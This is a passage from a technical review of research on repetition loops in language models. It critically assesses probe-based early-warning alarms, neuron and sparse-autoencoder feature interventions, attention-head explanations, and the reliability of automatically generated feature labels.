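Here r is the average score in ordinary reasoning. The sum S grows when scores are above r and shrinks when they are below it, but never goes under zero. The alarm goes off once S has stayed above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. The researchers set h by multiplying the highest sum in a set of ordinary transcripts by 1.2 to 1.5, depending on the model. They set p between 3 and 5.

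In this invented example, r is −2, the highest ordinary sum is 5 and the factor is 1.2, so h is 6. With p equal to 3, the alarm goes off at sentence 8.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Sum S | Above 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | No |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | No |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | No |
| 6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | Yes |
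| 7 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16.5 | Yes, third in a row |

Duan and colleagues tested the alarm on eight reasoning models, with at least 50 looping and 50 ordinary transcripts for each. It went off before the onset in 64% to 76% of the loops, but it also went off in 24% to 34% of the ordinary transcripts. For the loops caught early, the average lead was between 1,306 and 1,872 tokens.

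| Model | Loops caught early | Ordinary transcripts flagged | Average lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 |

The paper describes this as high predictability with few false alarms, which is generous. Its test sets contain about as many loops as ordinary transcripts, but loops are rarer in real use. If ten answers in 1,000 looped, an alarm with Qwen3-8B's rates would catch about six of them early and also flag 297 ordinary answers.

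Some of the early catches are also luck. Any alarm before the onset counts as a success, so an alarm that went off at the first sentence of every transcript would catch every loop with the longest possible lead. Qwen3-8B's alarm goes off in 30% of transcripts that never loop. If it goes off by chance about as often in transcripts that later loop, nearly half of its early catches could be due to chance. The long average lead is ambiguous because a chance alarm can come at any time. When the researchers dropped the requirement of several sentences in a row, the alarm caught more loops with a longer lead, but flagged 40% to 62% of ordinary transcripts.

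*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes a stricter scoring rule for a different kind of alarm, under which an alarm counts only if it goes off inside a marked sentence. That rule would be too strict here because it would give no credit for correctly forecasting a loop. A fairer test would compare how often the alarm goes off in the last 1,000 tokens before a loop with how often it goes off in a stretch of the same length, at a similar point, in transcripts that don't loop.

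Even so, 64% is clearly more than 30%, and the gap is at least as wide in the other seven models, so the probe seems to carry some information about upcoming loops. That information could be that the model has stopped producing new ideas, or just that the puzzle is of a difficult type, since the paper does not say whether the looping and ordinary transcripts came from the same tasks.

The alarm test used greedy decoding, which makes forecasting easier because the text so far completely determines what comes next. With random sampling, the same text can lead to a loop on one run and an answer on another, depending on random draws that no probe could predict. The table of temperatures suggests that this happens often.

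*Detection Is Not Early Warning* cites a probe that illustrates how hard forecasting can be. The probe predicts from a reasoning model's activations whether the model will use up its entire token budget. On one model its AUROC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The loop probes of Duan and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.988 and 1.000, but they only had to recognize loops that had already begun. The two results are not directly comparable, because a model can also exhaust its budget without looping.

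Duan and colleagues compared their alarm with a text-based rule in one test. They interrupted statement loops by inserting "Conclude now and provide the answer.", either when a sentence had occurred three times or when the alarm went off. The model then had 4,000 tokens to finish. Interrupting at the alarm, which came earlier, raised the share of transcripts in which the model completed its reasoning by 2 to 8 percentage points over the text rule. With 50 loops per model, that is one to four more transcripts. The test didn't measure whether the answers were right, or any harm from interrupting the roughly 30% of ordinary transcripts that the alarm flags by mistake.

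### Active units and units that contribute

The eight models in the alarm test all write long reasoning, and they looped on problems chosen to cause looping. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies repetition in 23 ordinary base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. It examines neurons, the model's built-in units, rather than SAE features.

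Each layer of these models contains a block that computes values for thousands of units. Every unit has a fixed output vector, and the block multiplies each vector by the unit's value and adds everything up to get its output. A unit with a large value may still matter little if its output vector is short. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish a unit's activity, which is its value, from its contribution to the block's output. If u is the unit's value times its output vector and m is the block's whole output, the contribution is

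$$\frac{u \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a block has two units. Unit A has the value 10 and the output vector (−0.1, 0), so it adds (−1, 0). Unit B has the value 1 and the output vector (4, 4), so it adds (4, 4). The block's output is (3, 4). A's contribution is −3/25 = −0.12 and B's is 28/25 = 1.12, which add up to 1. Unit A is ten times as active as unit B, but it slightly opposes the block's output.

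This is a useful warning for anyone reading SAE features, because a feature's value is also a measure of activity.

In the experiments, the researchers used a simpler formula that divides the length of u by the length of m. It gives unit A a contribution of 0.20. Since the result is never negative, it cannot distinguish a unit that promotes repetition from one that counteracts it.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to find the relevant units and penalized it for using many. Between 20 and 61 units per model were enough to identify repetition in held-out examples with an accuracy of 0.966 to 0.988. The doubts about Duan and colleagues' probes also apply here, because repetitive and ordinary samples differ in their text.

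In one intervention, the researchers amplified or reduced the pattern of activity that these units show during repetition. Moving from the strongest reduction to the strongest amplification raised the repetition rate by 0.119 on average. In the other, they scaled the units selected by contribution, which raised the rate by 0.029. They warn against ranking the two methods by these numbers, because the intervention strengths are on different scales. Both effects went in the expected direction in all 23 models, and in most of them the text stayed about as predictable to the unmodified model. This is evidence for claim (c), that the units help to produce repetition, but it doesn't show how early they do so.

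A monitor built on such units may also work less well after the model is trained further. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and compared how well the original model's repetition pattern and a newly fitted one separated repetitive from ordinary text. After training on example answers, the original pattern achieved about 94% of the new pattern's separation. After training on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, both chosen to reduce repetition, it achieved only 70%. So a monitor might need refitting after training meant to prevent loops.

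### A lead that comes from the definition

Wang and colleagues also mapped the selected units' activity in two dimensions, where repetitive and ordinary text occupy different regions, and tracked individual outputs on the map token by token. In several examples, the path began to move toward the repetitive region before the text counted as repetitive. They suggest that the internal change may come before the visible repetition.

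Part of this lead comes from the definition of onset. Established repetition begins with the second consecutive occurrence of the repeated unit, so any signal during the first occurrence counts as early. This includes the value of 2.3 in the third sentence of the Lisbon reply. If the repeated unit were a 200-token paragraph, a signal could come up to 200 tokens "early" and still fall within the paragraph's first occurrence.

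The average lead in Duan and colleagues' study, more than 1,300 tokens, is too long to explain this way unless the repeated passages were very long.

Movement during a first occurrence could still be a real precursor, since the passage has not yet been copied, but a passage counts as a first occurrence only once it has been repeated. The model's activations don't depend on later tokens, so they are the same whether the model goes on to repeat the passage or ends the reply there. If the Lisbon reply had stopped after its third sentence, the value would still have been 2.3, but nobody would have called it a warning. To measure how well such movement predicts repetition, researchers would need to collect every passage where it occurs, including those in ordinary replies, and count how many the model goes on to repeat.

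## Steering and switching off features to test for causes

A feature could activate before every loop without helping to cause it. Suppose an answer about packing for Lisbon runs out of new content, and this both makes the model repeat itself and activates a "repetitive text" feature. The feature would be an excellent warning sign, but removing it would not prevent the loop. Recordings would look the same if the feature did help to cause the loop, so testing claim (c) requires intervening on the feature.

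### Two ways to change a feature

In the formula for steering, a coefficient λ sets how much of the feature's direction d_i researchers add to the activation x:

$$x' = x + \lambda d_i$$

In the toy dictionary from the first section, the activation is (2.3, 1.5), and the second feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 2. Steering with λ = 2 moves the activation to (3.5, 3.1). To switch the feature off, researchers subtract its value times its direction, which gives (1.1, −0.1). The model's later layers then continue from the changed activation.

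Amplifying a feature shows whether it can cause repetition, while switching it off during a naturally occurring loop shows whether it was contributing to that loop. The second test matters more for interpreting a collapse, because a feature that causes loops when amplified might never be active in the loops users see.

### A search for features that cause repetition

Yao and colleagues searched for repetition features in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs published by other researchers. Repetition isn't tied to any particular word or phrase, so they looked for features by their effect on the output.

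They first narrowed the search to two layers in each model. In their example prompt, "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack", the next token "Jack" would continue the repetition and "Jackson" would end it. If u is the direction that favors a given token and r is the activation at a layer, the layer's contribution to repetition is

$$r \cdot (u_{\text{Jack}} - u_{\text{Jackson}})$$

Across eight prompts, middle and final layers contributed the most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers chose layers 24 and 29. The prompts were already full of repetition, so this method favors layers that help continue a loop, which may not be the layers where the loop starts.

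Next, they amplified every feature in the chosen layers, one at a time, while the model answered questions. They called a feature a "repetition feature" if the repeat score of the output reached 0.4, and a "common feature" otherwise. The questions came from three sets. One contains requests for lists, such as citrus fruits or countries beginning with G, and the other two contain academic and everyday questions.

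Finally, they either amplified all the repetition features together or switched them off by setting their values to 0.01. For comparison, they amplified an equal number of randomly chosen common features. The table shows the repeat scores for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Questions | Original | Common features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
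| Enumeration | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Academic | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Everyday | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Amplifying the repetition features has a large effect, and a few features account for much of it. On enumeration questions, amplifying just the most influential tenth of them raised the score to 0.46. The paper lists ten such features for this layer and question set, so a tenth would be one feature. The other models and layers show the same pattern.

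Switching the features off has a much smaller effect, lowering the score by 0.09 on enumeration questions and by only 0.02 on each of the other sets. Yao and colleagues explain that switching features off can only help where the model was already repeating itself. That is plausible, since ordinary prose normally scores around 0.2. It also means that two of the three question sets provide very little evidence about whether these features contribute to natural loops.

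### Features for names, dates and equations

None of the paper's descriptions of its repetition features mentions repetition, so searching the labels for that word would have missed them all. The features that turned up on at least two question sets mostly concern names, time and mathematics. Two features in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B turned up on all three sets, and they are described as "numerical values associated with dates and times" and "mathematical symbols and structures within equations". Others on the list concern evil, waste disposal and a person named Russell.

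When the researchers amplified a Gemma 2 2B feature for "phrases related to durations and periods of time", the model answered a physics question with "period period period" and went on to repeat "time" and "span". At this strength, the feature probably raises the scores of time-related words so much that the model chooses them over all others. Amplifying a feature for almost any other topic strongly enough might cause a similar loop.

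That explanation doesn't fit every case. A feature for names of places or people made a model copy the user's question about negative distance several times. The question contains no names, so the feature seems to have encouraged copying or disturbed the model in some other way.

### Selecting features by their result

The researchers picked features because they raised the repeat score and then reported that these features raise it, so part of the result follows from how they chose the features. Scores also vary from answer to answer, so a search through a dictionary of about 32,000 features will turn up some that raised the score only by chance.

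Chance can't explain all of the features that passed, though. For layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the paper lists 10 repetition features for enumeration questions, 14 for academic questions and 11 for everyday ones. Six features are on more than one list. Three lists of these sizes drawn at random from the dictionary would overlap only about 1% of the time. But 21 of the 27 different features are on only one list, so most either depend on the kind of question or passed by chance. The lists may also be incomplete, because a case study in the same paper switches off ten Llama "repetitive features" that appear on none of them.

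The main defense against the selection problem is the comparison with common features, which barely changed the score. By definition, each of these features had scored below 0.4, so the comparison group could not contain a strong cause of loops. This apparent circularity matters little in practice because nearly all of the 32,000 features are common, so a purely random draw would have given almost the same group.

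A more serious worry is how strongly the researchers amplified the common features. The paper describes λ as 1.5 to 2 times the feature's original activation level in one place and as 2 in another. Under the first description, a feature that is inactive on a question gets nothing added, and most features are inactive at any given token. The comparison group would then have been largely unsteered, so its flat scores would be weak evidence.

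The repeat score counts single words, so it can also rise without a loop. For example, amplifying a feature for political campaigns raised the score from 0.06 to 0.16 because the answers kept mentioning presidents. To partly address this, Yao and colleagues judged 100 pairs of texts by eye and used these judgments to set the threshold of 0.4. The answer about periods scored 0.54 and counted as repetitive, while an answer that used the same cry for help twice scored 0.35 and did not. A score of 0.62 therefore probably reflects repetition that a reader would notice. But the paper doesn't report how often answers without noticeable repetition also reach 0.4, and the ratings cannot show why a text repeats.

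### What disappears when the features are off

The drop from 0.28 to 0.19 on enumeration questions is the study's best evidence about natural repetition. Setting a feature to 0.01 makes almost no difference if it was already inactive, so some of these features must have been active while the model wrote its lists.

However, lists are full of names and dates, so features for these should be active whether or not the model repeats itself. Switching them off might reduce repetition simply by making the model worse at listing. In one of the paper's examples, the user gives three names beginning with A and asks for as many more as possible. The unmodified model cycles through "Arthur, Adam, Alan, Alex, Anthony, Andrew". With ten name features switched off, it adds only "Anna" and then asks the user to send more. The repeat score falls from 0.62 to 0.13, and the researchers say that answer quality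 was unaffected, but the user gets a much shorter list.

The researchers amplified common features for comparison but report no test in which they switched common features off. Such a test would help, because if switching off ordinary name features lowered the score just as much, the repetition features would have no special role. The drop in Llama may also be partly due to chance. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the most influential tenth of the repetition features in layer 24 raised the enumeration score from 0.29 to 0.36, a change almost as large in the opposite direction.

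### Pushing a model too hard

Steering too strongly can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may then output loops or gibberish whatever the steering direction represents. This is called over-steering. Because of it, loops that appear during steering don't by themselves show that the steered feature causes repetition.

Yao and colleagues chose their steering strength to avoid such a breakdown. To check output quality, they also report perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict, but only for models with the repetition features switched off. This check therefore cannot rule out over-steering in the amplified models.

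Even the results of switching features off are hard to interpret. On enumeration questions, switching them off lowered perplexity from 16.72 under greedy decoding to 10.39 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 8.70 to 23.14 in GPT-2. The rise doesn't necessarily indicate damage, because looping text is much easier to predict than text without loops.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) provide better evidence about over-steering. They studied neurons in four base models with about two to three billion parameters each. From each model they collected 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals. They selected the neurons whose average activation increased most from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. The Qwen Team later used a similar method to select features. Both methods select units by their activity, which doesn't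 guarantee that a unit contributes to the output.

Hiraoka and Inui then took 100 new texts per model that did not repeat and, from the 51st token onward, added 1.0 to the value of each selected neuron. Many texts began to loop, and more did so when the researchers activated more neurons. Activating randomly selected neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. The researchers suggest that unstable internal states can contribute to repetition too.

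Activating repetition neurons also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. With 500 activated in Gemma-2B, or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose above 100. GPT-2, a much older model, scored 18.34 on the same text. Many of the loops at these settings could therefore be symptoms of general damage.

In one Gemma-2B text about kitchen sinks, however, the model finished its sentence after the researchers activated the neurons, then copied, in order, whole sentences from before the intervention. This looks much more like a natural loop than the output of a broken model, which would more likely be something like "period period period". The example suggests that these neurons make the model more likely to reuse its earlier text.

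### Most loops survive without the selected neurons

Hiraoka and Inui also set the repetition neurons to zero from the onset of loops that the models had produced by themselves, a test that matters more for interpreting a collapse. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings for selecting the neurons. Zeroing random neurons reduced looping less, and perplexity on ordinary text rose only moderately in the three English models. This is good evidence for claim (c) because the loops arose naturally and the experiment included random neurons for comparison.

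Most of the loops continued even with these neurons switched off. The researchers conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. That estimate may be too low if several neurons have the same effect, because removing one would then change little even if it had been contributing.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes an example of such backup in Google's Gemma 4 chat models, which tend to get stuck when listing constellations or television episodes. In the smallest model, editing the weights to zero the three neurons that most favored looping cut the loops from 13 to 4 in 128 answers. The four answers that still looped got stuck on the name of a constellation, so other neurons could evidently sustain the failure. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output, so that it worked against the loop, eliminated all 13.

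The same one-neuron edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers when tested with new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts. It stopped five loops and caused three new ones. The researchers had chosen the edit because it worked on the original prompts, so this is another case of the selection problem, which showed up in the new test. Their final edits did better, reducing loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new answers across four Gemma 4 models. In some of the models, these edits clearly beat random ones of the same size.

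The study also casts doubt on choosing layers by how strongly they promote the next repeated token, as Yao and colleagues did. When the researchers removed layers one at a time in the smallest Gemma 4 model, layers 13 to 15 appeared to be the main source of the repeated token. But editing those layers did not work best, and the final edit changed layers 10 and 12. The layers that write the repeated word may only be passing on a result computed in earlier layers. The measurements were also unstable. When the researchers examined six loops in each model, the layer with the strongest effect was never the one they had originally selected.

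Stopping the repetition did not always fix the answer. When the researchers let the two larger models write longer answers, the models often went over the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens, rephrasing and correcting themselves without reaching a conclusion. The edits mostly turned verbatim loops into this kind of revision. A component can therefore cause repeated wording, as claim (c) requires, but removing it may not stop the conversation from going wrong in the sense of claim (d).

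### Attention heads that copy

Attention heads, the components that let a model draw on particular earlier tokens, are also candidate causes of repetition, along with features and neurons. An induction head draws on the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "light jacket" has already appeared, such a head can help the model write "jacket" after "light". This is useful for quoting and for following examples in a prompt, but it could also keep a loop going.

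Hiraoka and Inui checked whether their repetition neurons sit in the same layers as induction heads. In Gemma-2B, the two groups share some layers, but induction heads are most common in layer 14 and repetition neurons in layer 18, the last. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, their layers don't match well. Sharing a layer would be only weak evidence of a connection. According to *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui followed up in 2025 by disabling components at chosen depths, which reduced repetition while preserving the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

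*LoopGuard* (2026) attributes loops to a collapse of attention, in which heads lock onto a short repeated passage at the end of the text. Its attention maps during loops show narrow stripes where the heads keep returning to the same few tokens. The maps alone cannot show that this causes the loop, because an induction head working normally would also return to the repeated passage, which contains the matching tokens.

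The same loop can also have different causes on different occasions. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested this in the Pythia family of base models by getting each model to write identical loops in two ways. In the "natural" condition, the prompt was the beginning of a human-written sentence that led into a loop. In the other condition, the prompt was the looping passage pasted in twice, giving the model a pattern to copy.

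Although the loops matched word for word, Pythia-1.4B gave the next token a high probability from the first cycle only after natural prompts. After pasted prompts, the probability started low and rose as the loop continued. The researchers also measured how strongly each head favored the loop's next token over the most likely alternative. Two heads favored it in both conditions, but after natural prompts their effect did not peak until the second cycle. A third head strongly favored it only after natural prompts, and a fourth only after pasted ones.

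Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts through one mechanism and, once the text contains enough repetition, also triggers the ordinary copying mechanism. If so, a feature for copying would help cause the later cycles but not the first. Its recorded activity would appear to track the loop, and switching it off might shorten the loop, but it would give no early warning. Mahaut and Franzon didn't disable any attention heads, so their evidence for separate mechanisms is still observational.

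### Changing the text, and a contrast from speech recognition

Researchers can also test for causes by changing the text instead of editing the activations. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) did this with models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the context and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repetition in both models they tested. The experiment shows that recent text is a cause of repetition, and an internal feature may be one step between the two. Researchers could test this by inserting the word while holding the feature at its usual value. If the model still repeated "purple" just as often, the feature would be a marker of the repetition but not a cause.

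In speech recognition, one marker of repetition was a poor place to intervene. OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text, sometimes repeats a word hundreds of times. Its decoder, the part that writes the text, uses self-attention to draw on the words already written and cross-attention to draw on the audio. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) recorded both during a loop. Self-attention activity rose and stayed high, so it would have made a good loop detector. Cross-attention activity peaked early and then declined.

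Glazer and colleagues then took 102 recordings that tended to cause loops and replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on clean audio. Replacing cross-attention in layer 23 fixed 76% of the cases, while replacing self-attention had no measurable effect in any layer. They suggest that a loop begins when the decoder stops tracking the audio, and that the high self-attention activity is a consequence. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't apply directly to a chat model, which has no audio to track. But the result shows that a signal can stay high throughout a loop even though changing the component that produces it doesn't stop the loop.

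## What a feature's label does and does not say

People who use an SAE to monitor a chat model often have no steering results. They see a feature's value and its label, so their conclusions depend on how well the label describes the feature.

### Words about repetition

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists a GPT-2 small feature that GPT-3.5 labeled "terms related to the concept of repetition". GPT-4o mini gave it a similar label, "terms associated with repetition and monotony". The words whose scores the feature raises most include "repetitive", "repetition", "repeating" and "tedious".

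The label seems accurate when read literally, but words about repetition are different from text that repeats. The sentence "His speeches are tedious and repetitive" contains two of the feature's words but repeats nothing, while the Lisbon reply keeps mentioning a light jacket and uses none of those words.

The SAE takes GPT-2's activations from before the first layer, where each one depends only on the current token and its position. No feature at this point can indicate that a phrase has appeared before, which rules out the other reading.

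The feature is active on 0.04% of tokens, or one in 2,500. The "repetition" feature that Gao and colleagues kept finding in the same model was active on about 20% of tokens, or about 500 times as often, so features with nearly the same name can behave very differently.

### Telling five explanations apart

Suppose a feature labeled "repetitive text" becomes more active during a chat model's reply. The model may be stuck in a loop, but the feature could also be responding to words about repetition, text copied from earlier, list formatting, or a single token that is common in loops, such as "Wait".

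Five test texts would distinguish these explanations. The table shows the feature value that each explanation predicts.

| What the feature responds to | Review that calls a speech repetitive | Reply that copies out the question once | List of ten different items | Ordinary dialogue containing "Wait" | Unrequested loop, in prose without "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about repetition | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
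| Copying of earlier text | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
| List format | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| The token "Wait" | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Unrequested loops only | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

Every pair of rows differs in at least one column. Copying and looping are the hardest to tell apart because they differ only in the column for the copied question. The Qwen Team's repetition features had high values on copied questions, so they fit the copying row.

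Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran similar tests on features for reasoning. They selected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few of the tokens associated with each feature into text without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features activated. For the rest, a language model helped them find text without reasoning that activated each feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

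Researchers who choose repetition features by comparing looping and ordinary text could make the same mistake. They could take a feature for "Wait" or "But" as an early warning of a loop, since both words were especially common just before the loops that Duan and colleagues studied.

### How researchers score labels

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used way of writing and testing labels. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each label from 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. The passages came from a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers put the cost at $200 per million features.

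To score a label with a test called "detection", researchers give a language model the label and new passages and ask which passages activate the feature. In a related test, "fuzzing", they mark some tokens in each passage and ask the model whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

A label's accuracy score depends heavily on which passages researchers test it on. Suppose a feature labeled "repetitive text" responds only to song refrains. Given 100 refrains and 100 passages of ordinary prose, someone using the label would correctly predict which ones activate the feature. If researchers replaced the ordinary prose with 100 form letters and looping chat replies, that person would wrongly predict that all of these activate it too, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

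Randomly chosen passages are unlikely to expose this error because loops are rare. If one passage in 1,000 contained a loop, a random sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. The label could then get a high score even if the feature never responded when a chat model looped.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test feature labels using sentences that resemble a feature's activating passages but don't activate it. These "close negatives" were better at showing that a label was wrong. They note that labels tend to be too broad and to miss when a feature responds to several unrelated things. They got better labels by listing a feature's components separately and revising the list repeatedly.

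*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for missed cases more directly, by checking whether a feature is active on new text that resembles its known examples. For a repetition feature, that text should include loops from the chat model to be monitored.

Manual checks also suggest that labeling errors are common. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* examined the labels of the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2. It used Delphi, a labeling library from the research group EleutherAI, and judged 38% of the labels faulty. With so few features, the true rate could plausibly be between about a quarter and a half.

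A good average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful parts of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions that have some parts fixed at random values. Labels for the partly random versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. The true gap may be smaller or larger, because such scores are imprecise. Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that two should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed.

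In 2025, Paulo and Belrose tested feature labels by replacing the real feature values in a model with values predicted from the labels. If the labels described the features fully, the model should have kept working almost as well, but the results were mostly negative.

### Weak activations and long loops

Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's strongest examples were concise and accurate for those examples but did not cover the feature's full range. Labels based on examples from across the whole range were more inclusive but sometimes too broad to be meaningful.

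This problem especially affects early warnings, which depend on moderate activations like the 2.3 in the Lisbon reply. Scoring the label separately for weak and strong activations would show how far to trust it at each strength.

Short excerpts can also hide repetition. If a model repeats a 60-token paragraph ten times, a 32-token excerpt covers about half of one copy. The excerpt contains no repetition, so the label will probably describe the paragraph's topic. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to work poorly on features that are active over longer contexts. Short excerpts may be one reason the features that caused repetition in Yao and colleagues' study had labels about names, time and mathematics.

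The SAEs may also have been trained only on short texts. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) cut every document to 1,024 tokens when they trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, although they also tested the SAEs on longer texts. Many loops in long reasoning or conversations start well after the first 1,024 tokens.

Ordinary SAEs also seem to favor local details. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) joined a Latin passage by Newton, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita into one text. On this text, the most active features in an existing kind of SAE had labels such as "Sentence endings or periods", and their values changed at almost every token.

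The researchers think this happens because SAE training treats each token separately. They added a training objective that encourages a fifth of the features to have similar values on neighboring tokens. In the resulting SAE, the strongest features stayed fairly steady within each passage and changed where one passage met the next. A feature for conversational collapse would need to be similarly steady, since the collapse can last for many messages, but a feature for the conversation's topic would be steady too.

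### What activates a feature and what it does

A label based on activating passages describes when a feature is active, which may have little to do with its effect on the output. Suppose a feature activates on repetitive text and makes the model more likely to end its reply. "Repetitive text" would be a fair label, but a high value would mean the model was more likely to stop.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine the two sides separately, using the model's weights instead of example passages. In the formulas from the first section, the encoder weights w_i determine when feature i is active, and the direction d_i is what it adds to the activation. Leaving out a normalization step, the scores for a token v are

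$$\text{input}_i(v) = w_i \cdot e_v, \qquad \text{output}_i(v) = d_i \cdot u_v$$

Here e_v is the vector that represents v when the model reads it, and u_v is the vector the model uses to score v as the next token. A high input score means reading v tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the model more likely to write v.

Liu and Deng then checked whether each feature's ten highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group, such as "cold", "ice" and "freezer". In Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any features in the first layers had a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Coherent groups of input tokens showed the opposite pattern, almost disappearing after the first third of the layers. These proportions depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose, but varying the cutoffs barely changed the pattern for output tokens.

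Averaged across layers, only about a quarter of features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B had coherent output tokens. The others can still matter, because a feature may change which earlier tokens the next layer's attention heads draw on without favoring any particular word. A feature that helps a model copy earlier text could well work this way, and neither list of tokens would reveal it.

Output labels can be quite reliable for features with coherent output tokens. To check their output scores, Liu and Deng switched off 100 such features in each layer they tested. They compared each with a feature of similar size that lacked coherent output tokens and was active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, switching off the coherent feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off the other feature did.

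Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, only slightly above the 0.5 that random guessing would score if half the test passages activated the feature. A researcher might therefore discard a label that describes the feature's effect well.

For such features, the researchers propose an intervention score. A language model reads text that the model under study wrote during steering and text it wrote normally. The label gets a high score if the first model finds it more probable after the steered text than after the normal text. The researchers compare features only at the same steering strength, because a very strong intervention can make the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. Yao and colleagues' "period period period" answer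 would be an example of such repetition.

Labeling methods are beginning to use this information. EleutherAI has experimented with showing the labeling model which words a feature promotes. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write a label from the feature's direction alone. They argue that labels based on observed behavior tend to be superficial. Their method also worked on features the model had not seen in training, but such labels still need testing.

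### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

An SAE may divide repetition among several narrower features instead of having one feature for it, which is called feature splitting. One feature might respond to repeated digits, another to repeated phrases and a third to repeated list items. An observer who watched only the phrase feature would miss a digit loop.

Feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs, is harder to notice. In the standard example, a feature for words that start with S is unexpectedly inactive on "short". A more specific feature for "short" is active there and also supplies the first-letter information, so the SAE can activate one fewer feature by leaving the general one off. Similarly, a feature for repeated apologies might absorb the general repetition feature whenever a model kept apologizing. The feature labeled "repetitive text"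 would then be inactive during an obvious loop.

Conversely, McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that many different features can have the same explanation. A search for "repetitive text" may therefore return a group of features that behave differently, with nothing in the label to help choose between them.

Training a second SAE on the same model can change the features too. For example, if an activation is (3, 4), a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the values 3 and 4, while one with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) gives 5 and 0. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but someone using the first dictionary might see two active features, labeled "repeated words" and "polite phrases", while someone using the second might see only one, labeled "repeated thanks".

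Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much an SAE's features depend on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens and looked for one-to-one matches between each run's features and those of the largest run. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million.

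These percentages don't mean that all the other features are wrong. Paulo and Belrose had already found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, so even two full-sized runs might not match closely. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and fall into groups that do recur between runs. This suggests that different SAEs often divide the same information differently, as in the toy example.

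Label scores do little to reveal this instability. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, training on more data made features more reproducible but did not consistently improve their label scores, and some SAEs trained on less data scored better. Researchers should therefore check whether a similar repetition feature appears in a separately trained SAE before attributing it to the model.

### Base-model labels on a chat model

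Further training can also change what activates a feature. This matters for the Qwen Team's recordings, which seem to come from applying an SAE trained on a base model to a chat model.

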